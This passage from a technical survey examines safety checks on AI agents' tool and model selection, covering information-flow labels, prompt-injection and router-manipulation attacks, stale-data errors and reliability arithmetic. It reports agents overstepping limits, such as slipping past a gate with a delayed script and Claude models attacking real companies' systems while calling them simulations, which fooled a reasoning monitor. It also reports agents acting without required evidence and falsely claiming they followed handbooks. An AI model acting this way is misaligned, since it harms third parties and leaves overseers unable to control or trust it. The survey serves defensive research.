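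Simple rules about where data went did better. They flagged patterns such as retrieving records in bulk and then sending them to an outside address. When applied to whole plans, the rules flagged nine of the ten violations and none of the eight harmless plans that Ahad and colleagues used for comparison. However, the same team had designed both the rules and the scenarios.

### Labels that follow the data

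*Information-flow control* tracks data more systematically. A trusted program attaches a label to each piece of data and works out a new label whenever something combines or transforms the data. A gate checks the label before the data leaves the system. Rewording the text does not change the label, so a summary of the salary file is as restricted as the file.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind called FIDES. One part of the label lists the people who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only people on both lists may read a text based on both:

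$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}.$$

The gate allows an email only if every recipient is on the resulting list. In the office example, only a few managers may read the salary file, while anyone may read the industry figures. So only those managers may read the summary, and the gate blocks the email to the mailing list.

The other part of the label records whether the data is trusted. This protects against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in an email or web page. Data is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and the gate refuses consequential calls that untrusted data could have influenced.

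Such tracking is difficult with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which of its inputs influenced a particular sentence of its output. Assuming that all of them did is safe, but a single email from an outsider would then make all the model's later output untrusted, and the agent could hardly do anything.

FIDES therefore hides restricted data from the model that plans the work. The planner sees a placeholder for the email's text and can pass it to another tool without reading the text. If the task requires reading the text, a second model without tools reads it and stores its answer behind another placeholder. When the plan depends on the content, the system can limit the answer to yes or no, so a malicious email can influence the plan by only one bit. The tests did not include this restriction.

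Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious goals. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. None succeeded with the checks on, whether or not the agent used placeholders. The placeholders mainly helped the agent complete more tasks despite the checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

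| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. A better model can recover part of the loss. In the travel tasks, GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders, and replacing it with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% to 68%. Other losses are harder to avoid because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

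Google DeepMind's CaMeL system (2025) also separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, tags each value with its permitted uses, and applies the security policy to each tool call.

The privileged model writes its plan as a program before it sees any results, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. The researchers had to add it before the agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. They consider this a modest amount of work that developers do once for each set of tools.

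Another limitation, according to *CaMeLoT*, is that CaMeL's policies concern individual steps, so they cannot naturally express a requirement on the whole run, such as that the customer eventually receives a refund. CaMeL also depends on its interpreter being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports leaks and other flaws in CaMeL's defences, and uses a formally verified interpreter for its own agent.

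The computer can also check the flow before the program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes code in a language whose type system, the set of rules used for this check, rejects programs that could leak secrets. Agents could still summarize classified incident reports by sending the text through a trusted model.

### Budgets that can only shrink

ChainCaps labels each value with the places it may still go, instead of the people who may read it. Jiang and colleagues call this list the value's *budget*. If tool $t$ uses the values $x_1,\dots,x_k$ to produce $y$, then

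$$B(y)=\mathrm{Pass}(t)\cap B(x_1)\cap\dots\cap B(x_k),$$

where $\mathrm{Pass}(t)$ is a limit that engineers set for everything the tool produces. For the office agent, the budgets might be as follows.

| Value or limit | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Salary file | the manager's screen |
| Industry figures | the manager's screen, the reports folder, email |
| Limit for the summarizer | the manager's screen, the reports folder, email |
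| Summary of both sources | the manager's screen |

Only the manager's screen appears in all of the first three rows, so the agent may show the summary to the manager but may not email it. Passing the summary through more tools can't add a destination, because budgets are combined by intersection. The gate therefore allows a value to go somewhere only if that destination was in the original budget of every source that contributed to the value. This holds for any selector if the budgets are right and every transfer passes through the gate. A signed token can authorize a deliberate exception, but only for one particular release and only once.

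Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, with five models from three companies. It cut the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and every model still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks. The checks added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the remaining leaks came from breaches of the no-bypass rule, not errors in the arithmetic. For example, the agent got around the gate by writing a script that ran later.

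On recorded runs with GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attack runs and a simplified version of FIDES blocked 16.1%. But the simplified version gave each value a single sensitivity label, whereas the real FIDES can use lists of permitted readers. The result therefore supports using detailed labels more than it supports choosing ChainCaps over FIDES.

Because the model mixes everything it reads, ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole conversation and shrinks it each time the model sees a restricted text. This wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced the figure to 20%, but a reset is safe only if the model keeps no notes or memory of what it has read.

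### Combining policies before the agent starts

Schneider and colleagues check the whole set of tools before the agent uses any of them. Each tool has a policy stating how sensitive its data is, whether it can send data outside, and which parts of the network it may run in. A program combines these policies by taking the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can never loosen the result. If no acceptable combination remains, the session doesn't start.

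The program has to check the whole set of tools together, because checking every pair can miss a conflict. For example, if one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone, but no zone permits all three.

In a catalogue of 16 policies, the default mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of sets of three. A more permissive mode, which lets tools with different sensitivity levels work together but keeps sensitive data inside the company, blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These are shares of all possible combinations, so they do not measure how much real work would stop, though they suggest it could be a lot. In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy, so the office agent could not have had its email tool and file reader in the same session, even to send a harmless message.

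The system also tracks the data the agent reads. If the agent opens a confidential document and then tries to send something outside, the system ends the session. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this part with three scenarios but give no measurements of how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

*Unsafe Only in Combination* (ICML 2026) describes *interaction-barrier shielding*, a method meant to interfere less. It assigns weights to dangerous combinations, such as an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. When a proposed call would complete one of these combinations, the system looks for the smallest change that makes the call acceptable. The method reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18% across three benchmarks. However, these figures are averages over particular attacks, and a selector that behaves as badly as it can would look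 for the cases where attacks still succeed.

### Who writes the labels

All these systems depend on correct descriptions of the data and tools. Costa and colleagues labelled every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, so their result of zero successful injections shows that the checks work when the labels are right. Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when they are wrong. In this test, expert-written budgets blocked all the attacks and none of the ordinary tasks. Naively written budgets blocked only 27.3% of the attacks and let the agent finish only half of the ordinary tasks.

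A good average can hide a serious gap. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, simulated catalogues of 200 tools, 60 of which read confidential data. Each of the 60 had an independent 8% chance of a label that wrongly allowed its data to leave. The gate then blocked 92% of attacks, but the chance that at least one of the sources was open is

$$1-(1-0.08)^{60}\approx 0.993,$$

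and the simulation found an open path in 99.4% of the catalogues. The arithmetic is the same as for a selector that keeps retrying against an imperfect gate. Keeping the chance of an open path below 5% would require an error rate of less than 0.09% per source.

In practice, labelling mistakes are not fully independent. Karunanithi asked 15 language models to label 114 real tools, 93 of which returned restricted data. On average, their labels blocked 89% of the attacks, but nine of the 15 labelled catalogues had at least one open path. Independent errors at the same rate would have left practically all of the catalogues open. Giving the models the organization's policy reduced the number of open catalogues to six. With the policy, the three strongest models made one mistake in 279 decisions, which left one of their catalogues open.

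An open path causes a leak only if the agent uses it, but anyone arguing for safety under the worst possible selector has to assume that it will. The tests must also cover every channel through which information can leave. In one simulation, all the wrong labels concerned email or files, so a test that tried only web requests detected no open catalogues, although 99.4% were open.

### What a correct label can miss

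Labels track the content of a message better than they track the decision to send it. Suppose the agent reads a salary from a file and then emails one of two stored public texts, depending on whether the salary is above a certain amount. Neither text contains anything from the file, so a check on the text's label allows both. The recipient still learns whether the salary is above that amount. By doing this 20 times with different amounts, the agent could reveal any whole-number salary up to about a million.

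FIDES does not prevent leaks of this kind, because its guarantee, called *explicit secrecy*, covers the direct movement of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. ChainCaps would block both emails, because its budget for the whole conversation applies to everything the agent sends after reading the file. The same rule also blocks harmless messages. Each system leaves some hidden routes open, such as the timing of calls in FIDES and information in the model's internal state in ChainCaps.

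The contents of a permitted message can also be wrong. In FIDES, a malicious email could cause the isolated model to return an empty or misleading summary. The planner would pass it on without reading it, and the gate would allow it if the policy accepts untrusted text in messages. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted content as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of emails from outsiders. A complete ban on inference would restrict the agent even more, since it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read something secret.

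## Failures at the point of selection

Leaking the salary file takes at least two calls, but a selector can also do harm with one badly chosen call or by omitting a call it should have made. The table sorts these failures by what goes wrong at the point of selection and gives an example of each for the booking agent.

| What goes wrong | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong component | The agent cancels a trip that the customer wanted to change | Allow only the tools that the customer's confirmed request needs |
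| Wrong inputs | It cancels the customer's other reservation | Compare the reservation number with the one the customer confirmed |
| Stale information | It cancels a trip that the customer began after the agent checked | Test the condition again in the same step as the cancellation |
| Missing call | It cancels without checking for flown trips | Refuse to cancel until the trace contains the check |
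| Unverified conditions | It refunds a fare in yen with a tool verified only for dollars | Test the tool's assumptions before every call |
| Another route | It runs a script that changes the database directly | Give the database password only to the gate |

Such failures are easy to overlook because the calls look normal. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. A cancellation tool, for example, may check that a reservation exists without checking that the policy allows the cancellation. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes the same pattern in 75 real incidents, where something passed a format check but the receiving system had no assurance about its origin, scope, freshness or meaning.

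### Routers that pick the wrong model

A *model router* is a selector that sends each query to one of several language models, typically a cheap one for easy queries and an expensive one for hard ones. GPT-5 includes such a router, according to *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In a common design, the router estimates the probability that the stronger model would give the better answer and chooses that model if the estimate is above a threshold.

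The threshold balances quality against cost and ignores safety, yet the models may differ greatly in how they respond to harmful requests. On 250 harmful prompts, the strong model in the RerouteGuard tests, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4%. The weak model, Mixtral, gave them to 76%. The combined system has the protections of whichever model the router picks. If a random share $s$ of these prompts goes to GPT-4o, the percentage of harmful answers is

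$$10.4\,s + 76\,(1-s),$$

which is 43.2% when the router splits them evenly. If the router behaves as badly as it can, it is 76%, and the strong model's better record counts for nothing.

Outsiders can influence a router's choice of model by adding text to a query. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack: those that waste money by sending easy queries to the expensive model, those that lower quality by sending hard queries to the weak one, and those that send harmful queries to a model less likely to refuse them. All four routers they tested were vulnerable, particularly to the first kind. The added text often made an easy query resemble a difficult one.

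Their defence is a detector in front of the router. It compares each new query with a few ordinary ones and takes a majority vote on whether they are of the same kind. It caught over 99% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries on average. However, the attacks tested already existed, and the detector is a learned classifier that an attacker could also study. For a safety claim to hold under any routing, every model in the pool must meet the requirement, or a trusted check must cover every model's answers.

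Some routers are meant to improve safety by sending each request to the model least likely to respond harmfully. Developers usually compare them with the best single model, and *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the result depends on how they choose that model. Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 test requests, and held back whole categories of request from training. The model that looked safest on the training categories produced harmful output for 11.3% of the requests in the held-back categories, compared with 8.2% for the router. The router did worse than the best model for each held-back group, which produced no harmful output but could only be identified in hindsight.

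The problem almost disappears when testers split the requests at random, because the training data then resembles the test data. Choosing the single model in hindsight lowered harm by 0.3 to 3 percentage points under random splits and by 4.5 to 11.3 points on new categories, depending on how many models were in the pool. A router that does well in a random-split test may therefore do much worse against a new kind of attack.

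Even the genuine gains from routing were small. In most of the pools that Bhatti and Vaddina tried, the router sent every new request to the model a developer would have picked anyway. Routing may also come too early to help an agent. On AgentDojo, where the safest models already did almost no harm, a perfect router that had to choose before the malicious text arrived could have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

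### The right tool with the wrong inputs

A gate may check the inputs to a call but still rely on the selector for its facts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier, itself a language model, that reviews an airline agent's proposed calls. In one task, the agent said a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and the verifier approved the payment. The payment tool refused it because the card did not have enough money. In another task, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a flight ran on the requested date, but the booking tool found no such flight.

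The tools' checks prevented harm in these two cases. A gate that looked up the balance and the timetable itself would have caught both errors without relying on those checks.

Some inputs are valid but refer to the wrong thing. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a headcount-planning document that the personnel department has temporarily left in a shared folder under the harmless name "Team Reference Sheet". Only managers and personnel staff may see it. The user is allowed to use the document-sharing tool, and nothing the agent can read marks this document as restricted, so even a more careful model could share it by mistake. The gate needs the document's access list, which the company probably stores in another system.

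### Acting on stale information

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* error happens when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it still held. Programmers have long known this problem from operating systems, where an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. Language models make the gap between check and use much longer because they process one tool's result before calling the next.

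Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first benchmark of these errors for agents. They hand-labelled 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, such as a calendar or an inbox, and a change between the two calls could make the action wrong.

The first of three defences, rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans, reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second was a monitor that checked for risky pairs of tools. It detected only 25% of the vulnerable tasks from the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% from the agent's own plans, because it classified each pair using only the tools' descriptions. The third combined the two tools into one, so that the check and the action ran without a model step in between. With all three defences, the share of executed runs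 containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three on 66 tasks.

Fusing had a much clearer effect on the length of the gap, which fell from an average of 1.77 seconds to 0.08. But another program can still change the data in that time. To close the gap completely, the database has to lock the record or test the condition in the same indivisible operation that makes the change.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several tests the database could apply at that moment, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or revoking a user's access. The simplest test refuses the action if anything has changed since the agent looked. A narrower one refuses only if the record in question has a new version number. The most precise test checks the conditions for the action again and ignores other changes.

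All three tests prevented every unsafe change in the main experiments, but they differed greatly in how much harmless work they blocked. When something had changed without affecting the action's safety, the first test blocked the action every time, the version test blocked it 80% of the time, and the test of the actual conditions never blocked it. An ordinary check was also run as a separate step just before the action. When the change came between the check and the action, this check let through unsafe changes in 45.5% of cases, the same as having no check.

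The precise test protects only against hazards that somebody wrote into its conditions. The researchers added five hazards outside those conditions, and the test stopped none of them. For example, an approval stored in a different table can change without affecting anything in the record that the database tests.

The version test can fail if the selector supplies the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen. In 14.7% of its decisions, the record's version had meanwhile changed to the number the model wrote, so the test passed and an unsafe change went through. No unsafe changes got through when the surrounding software recorded the number at the time of the read instead.

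The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page may change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. In other cases the action happens before the check. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw, since corrected, that let early versions of the programming agent Claude Code run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it.

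### Acting without the evidence

An agent may also act without the information it needs to justify the action. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench to measure this. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent must find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and establish that it qualifies for a refund. If the agent checks one charge and then refunds another, it fails, even if the amounts match and the second charge also qualified. A conventional program does the scoring, recording each fact the agent has learned, its source and the item it concerns.

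The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including finance and healthcare. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two different sets of supporting software. Eight of the ten combinations were right more than 90% of the time when asked only whether a proposed action should go ahead. When the agents had to investigate and then take one action themselves, their success rates ranged from 31% to 61%.

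Most of the difference came from agents acting before the evidence was complete, which happened in 37% to 67% of their attempts to act in these single-action cases. When agents waited for the evidence, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. In cases where the right decision was to do nothing, agents also gave up before finishing the required investigation 22% to 63% of the time.

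The agents did not see the benchmark's list of required evidence, so some of them may have had a different idea of how much was enough. That is a weaker excuse for their behavior in another experiment, in which Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents still acted in about half of the cases (20 to 23). Oddly, they acted in only 6 to 10 when the requester assured them that the missing record had been checked and was fine.

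An ordinary test does not reveal that an agent skipped a required check if the action turns out to be right. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted these near misses in runs that ended with the correct result. In these runs, 25.4% of the changes an ordinary agent made in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a look-up that the policy required beforehand. A system that guided the agent through the whole procedure reduced these figures to 15.6% and 34.7%. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent checks before it acts.

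An agent's own account is poor evidence that it followed its instructions. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow long company handbooks. Some agents retrieved every fact that should have stopped them and went ahead anyway. Others skipped a check and continued as if it had succeeded. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

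Reddy and colleagues put the checks outside the model, in four small programs that inspect each proposed change to the airline's database. One blocks changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session. With these programs, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition gave almost the same improvement.

Nearly all of the gain came from a different gate, which checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct. Another of the four gates was correct in only 5% of its refusals, so engineers have to test each gate separately. The gate that requires a prior read would not stop an agent that reads a record and ignores its contents, whereas the cancellation gate checks the facts themselves.

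If one of these gates crashes, the system lets the call through so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. The experiment was about improving an ordinary agent. Against a selector that behaves as badly as it can, letting the call through would be a serious hole, because any input that crashes the gate would also get past it.

### Components used outside their verified conditions

In the best-known failure of this kind, engineers chose the component, not a learned selector. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had not failed in this way.

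Part of this software aligned the navigation unit before launch. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because Ariane 4 had needed it for quick restarts after a late pause in the countdown. One step converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down.

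The backup unit could not take over because it ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed primary unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

In contract terms, the conversion assumed a value small enough to fit. That assumption was true on Ariane 4, but nobody tested it against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the navigation unit's specification. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the other three could not become too large. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real navigation units. The Board concluded that including the units could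 have revealed the fault.

A range check alone would not have saved the rocket, because the software did detect the error and then shut down, as its specification required. Shutting down is sensible when one unit has a random hardware fault, but identical copies share their design errors. The rocket needed a different fallback, or at least a unit that kept sending its best estimate.

The Board recommended that engineers explicitly state every restriction on a component's use and include flight-path data in specifications and tests. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary, announced that the alignment function would stop after lift-off and that a fault would no longer shut down the processor. People chose this component once and had years to review the decision. A learned selector may make a comparable choice at every step, so the restrictions have to be in a form that a gate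 can check.

Formal proofs do not remove the problem. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found over more than eight months of searching, in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The core of each system had machine-checked proofs.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
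| Verified protocols | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk or clients | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

The researchers looked specifically for errors in the protocols and found none, which suggests that the proofs worked. The bugs were in the assumptions around the proofs. One server relied on the operating system to deliver each client's request in one piece, and crashed when a request arrived in parts. Another relied on the network never duplicating a message. When it did, the server applied an old update a second time and could overwrite newer data. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs as verified.

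Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were usually only a few hundred lines long, so they can be tested thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to do this, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) compared a permission system for AI agents with its formal specification on randomly generated cases. On the 188th case, the specification allowed a command and the running system refused it. The program that checked permissions and the list of permissions were each correct, but they used different names for the same permission, so testing either part alone could not find the mismatch. This error only blocked a legitimate command, but a similar mismatch could have allowed a forbidden one.

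### Isolation that was not there

The no-bypass rule is an assumption about a system's surroundings, and it can be false for months before anyone notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Their instructions also did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

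Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear signs that they were real. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and has asked METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate.

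In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the environment as real. When Anthropic reran parts of that case, the model usually continued. A safety argument could not have relied on the model to detect the missing isolation and stop.

The safety argument could not have relied on every monitor either. Anthropic found in testing that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. PolicyGuard's verifier made a similar mistake when it accepted the agent's claim about the gift card. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably in tests.

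One of the incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company did not find it until August. A trusted program could have caught the configuration error much earlier by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and blocking the exercise if the connection succeeded.

That test would not be enough for every system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported a different problem days earlier, when several of its models broke out of a test environment that really was isolated. That environment would have passed a simple connection test, so engineers also have to look for weaknesses that a capable selector could exploit. In another case, from the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet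 access, and the model took unauthorized actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a task needs an open connection, the gate has to control which outside systems the model can reach and what it can do to them.

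## Failure rates when the selector chooses the inputs

The software failure that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had never occurred on Ariane 4, because Ariane 4 never produced the inputs that caused it. Many components that a selector can call have only this kind of evidence behind them, a count of failures over many runs rather than a proof of correctness.

What such a count is worth depends on the *operational profile*, which describes the kinds of input a program receives in use and how often each occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits the idea to work by Musa in 1993. If inputs of kind $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of the total, and the component fails on a fraction $f_i$ of them, its failure rate is

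$$\sum_i p_i f_i.$$

As Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, two people running the same program can therefore experience different failure rates. When a selector calls the component, the selector determines the shares $p_i$.

### The same component, forty times the failures

Suppose the booking agent's cancellation tool mishandles every reservation that includes a flight on a partner airline and handles all others correctly. Such reservations made up 0.1% of the test inputs, so the tool's failure rate in testing was 0.1%. The developers then retrain the language model, which learns to send simple cancellations to a newer tool and only the complicated ones to the old tool. Reservations with partner flights now make up 4% of the old tool's inputs, so its failure rate is 40 times higher than in testing, although nobody has changed the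 tool. A worst-case selector would send the old tool only reservations with partner flights, raising its failure rate to 100%.

The testers may not have known about the fault. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen tests include no reservation with a partner flight. In that case, the testers would have seen no failures and could have claimed, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 0.3%, which would have been correct for the mix they tested.

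Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Engineers can reasonably leave the rare faults alone when the group of users is stable, but not when an unrestricted selector chooses the inputs, because a fault that is rare under one pattern of use may be common under another.

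### Restoring the claim

If a worst-case proof shows that the component fails on no input, every $f_i$ is zero and the mix of inputs doesn't affect the failure rate. A proof that covers only some inputs is enough if a gate blocks the rest.

Without a proof, engineers can try to limit how far the mix shifts. Let $q_i$ be the shares in use. If no kind of input is more than $L$ times as common in use as in testing, then

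$$\sum_i q_i f_i \;\le\; L\sum_i p_i f_i.$$

With $L=5$, the cancellation tool would fail at most 0.5% of the time. But the limit has to hold for every kind of input, including kinds that nobody has thought of. A gate can enforce the limit only for the kinds it recognizes, by counting inputs of each kind and refusing any excess.

A limit on the total variation distance between the two mixes also limits the failure rate, since a distance of $\delta$ can raise the rate by at most $\delta$. This helps little when failures are rare. In the example, a shift of 3.9% of the inputs raised the rate from 0.1% to 4%. To guarantee a rate below 0.2%, engineers would have to show that the mix had shifted by less than one input in 1,000.

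The remaining option is to monitor the inputs. With the tested mix, about 1 in 1,000 calls would involve a partner flight. With the new mix, about 40 in 1,000 would, so a monitor that counted partner flights would detect the change within a few hundred calls, but the tool would have failed several times by then. A monitor that recorded only fares and destinations might never detect it.

Engineers who have measured the failure rate for each kind of input can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of inputs changes. Zhao notes that testers can deliberately try failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then reweight the results. The highest rate for any one kind would limit the overall rate for every selector only if the selector could not pick out the bad cases within a kind. If one in ten partner reservations caused a failure, a selector that could identify those reservations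 could make the tool fail every time by choosing only them.

### Three layers with different information

Engineers also have to combine failure rates when a system has several layers of checks. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, place each layer at the point where the information it needs becomes available. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing residents during rest periods.

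Before the robot moves, the first layer can check the language model's plan against the instructions, the caregiver's permissions and the home's rules. It cannot detect that a medical procedure is under way in room 15. The second layer detects this when it examines the robot's surroundings, and blocks the visit to that room. Neither layer can predict that a resident will step into the corridor a minute later, so a third layer controls the robot's motion and makes it wait.

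The robot is safe only if all three layers work. Let $U$, $O$ and $F$ be the events that the first, second and third layers meet their guarantees. The chain rule of probability gives

$$\Pr(U\cap O\cap F)=\Pr(U)\,\Pr(O\mid U)\,\Pr(F\mid U\cap O).$$

If these three probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, their product is about 0.941. Each figure must come from runs in which the earlier layers worked, but the layers need not be independent.

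If engineers measured each layer separately over all runs, they can instead add the failure probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, because the chance that at least one layer fails is never more than the sum. The probability that all three work is therefore at least

$$0.99+0.98+0.97-2=0.94.$$

The probability that every layer works is exactly 0.94 if the failures never coincide, and 0.97 if they overlap as much as possible. Overlapping failures raise this probability because the system fails on an input if any layer does, so a second failure on the same input makes no difference.

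The method matters more when the layers are less reliable. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a lower bound of 0.77 if they are separate measurements. If the first layer also removes plans that would cause trouble later, the conditional figures might be 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.857. Strong layers cannot make up for a weak one. With separate measurements, if the second layer's figure drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the lower bound drops from 0.77 to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

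All these figures depend on the mix of plans the language model produces. Bensalem and colleagues accept that engineers must measure the figures again whenever the model changes. For a worst-case selector, the first layer's 0.99 is useful only if it holds for every plan the selector might write.

### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that any adequate design needs at least three layers. Their proof assumes that a design must check permission before the agent observes the world, can check whether the surroundings are suitable only afterward, and can check whether motion is safe only while the agent moves. Three stages follow almost immediately from these assumptions. A single program that checked at all three stages would count as three layers with hidden boundaries, so the result is mainly about when checks happen.

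The assumptions don't fit every agent. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer has not flown, and the booking agent has to look that up, so nobody can decide beforehand whether a cancellation is permitted. Bensalem and colleagues also argue that advance guarantees about motion either inherit the flaws of a model or are too cautious to be practical. The drone library of Tsai and colleagues does rely on a model, but its advance guarantee still lets the planner switch freely among 81 controllers. Three layers therefore look like a sensible design for many robots, but not a requirement for all agents.

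One alternative the paper discusses is to train the model itself to behave safely. Bensalem and colleagues see this as a complement to the layers and doubt that it could replace them, because someone still has to certify the result, but they leave the question open.

Another approach is to require yes-or-no guarantees instead of probabilities. The objection that a language model's randomness makes such a guarantee ill-defined for the whole system goes too far, because an invariant that holds for every possible selection also holds for random ones. A stronger objection is that sensors are noisy and surroundings change.

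They also concede that checking in sequence may take too long for fast control loops, so they restrict the proposal to agents that have time to plan. They also acknowledge that the safety figures don't measure usefulness.

### A tested channel with a simple backup

Adding a layer that has to work can only lower the chance that everything works. A backup can raise the chance of safety, but the gain depends on whether it fails together with the part it backs up.

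Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Their work grew out of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The second is hard-wired and much simpler.

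If two tested channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, the product of their rates is one in a million, but both may fail together more often than that because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on $0.01\times0.1\times0.1$ of all demands, which is one in 10,000, or 100 times the product of their overall rates.

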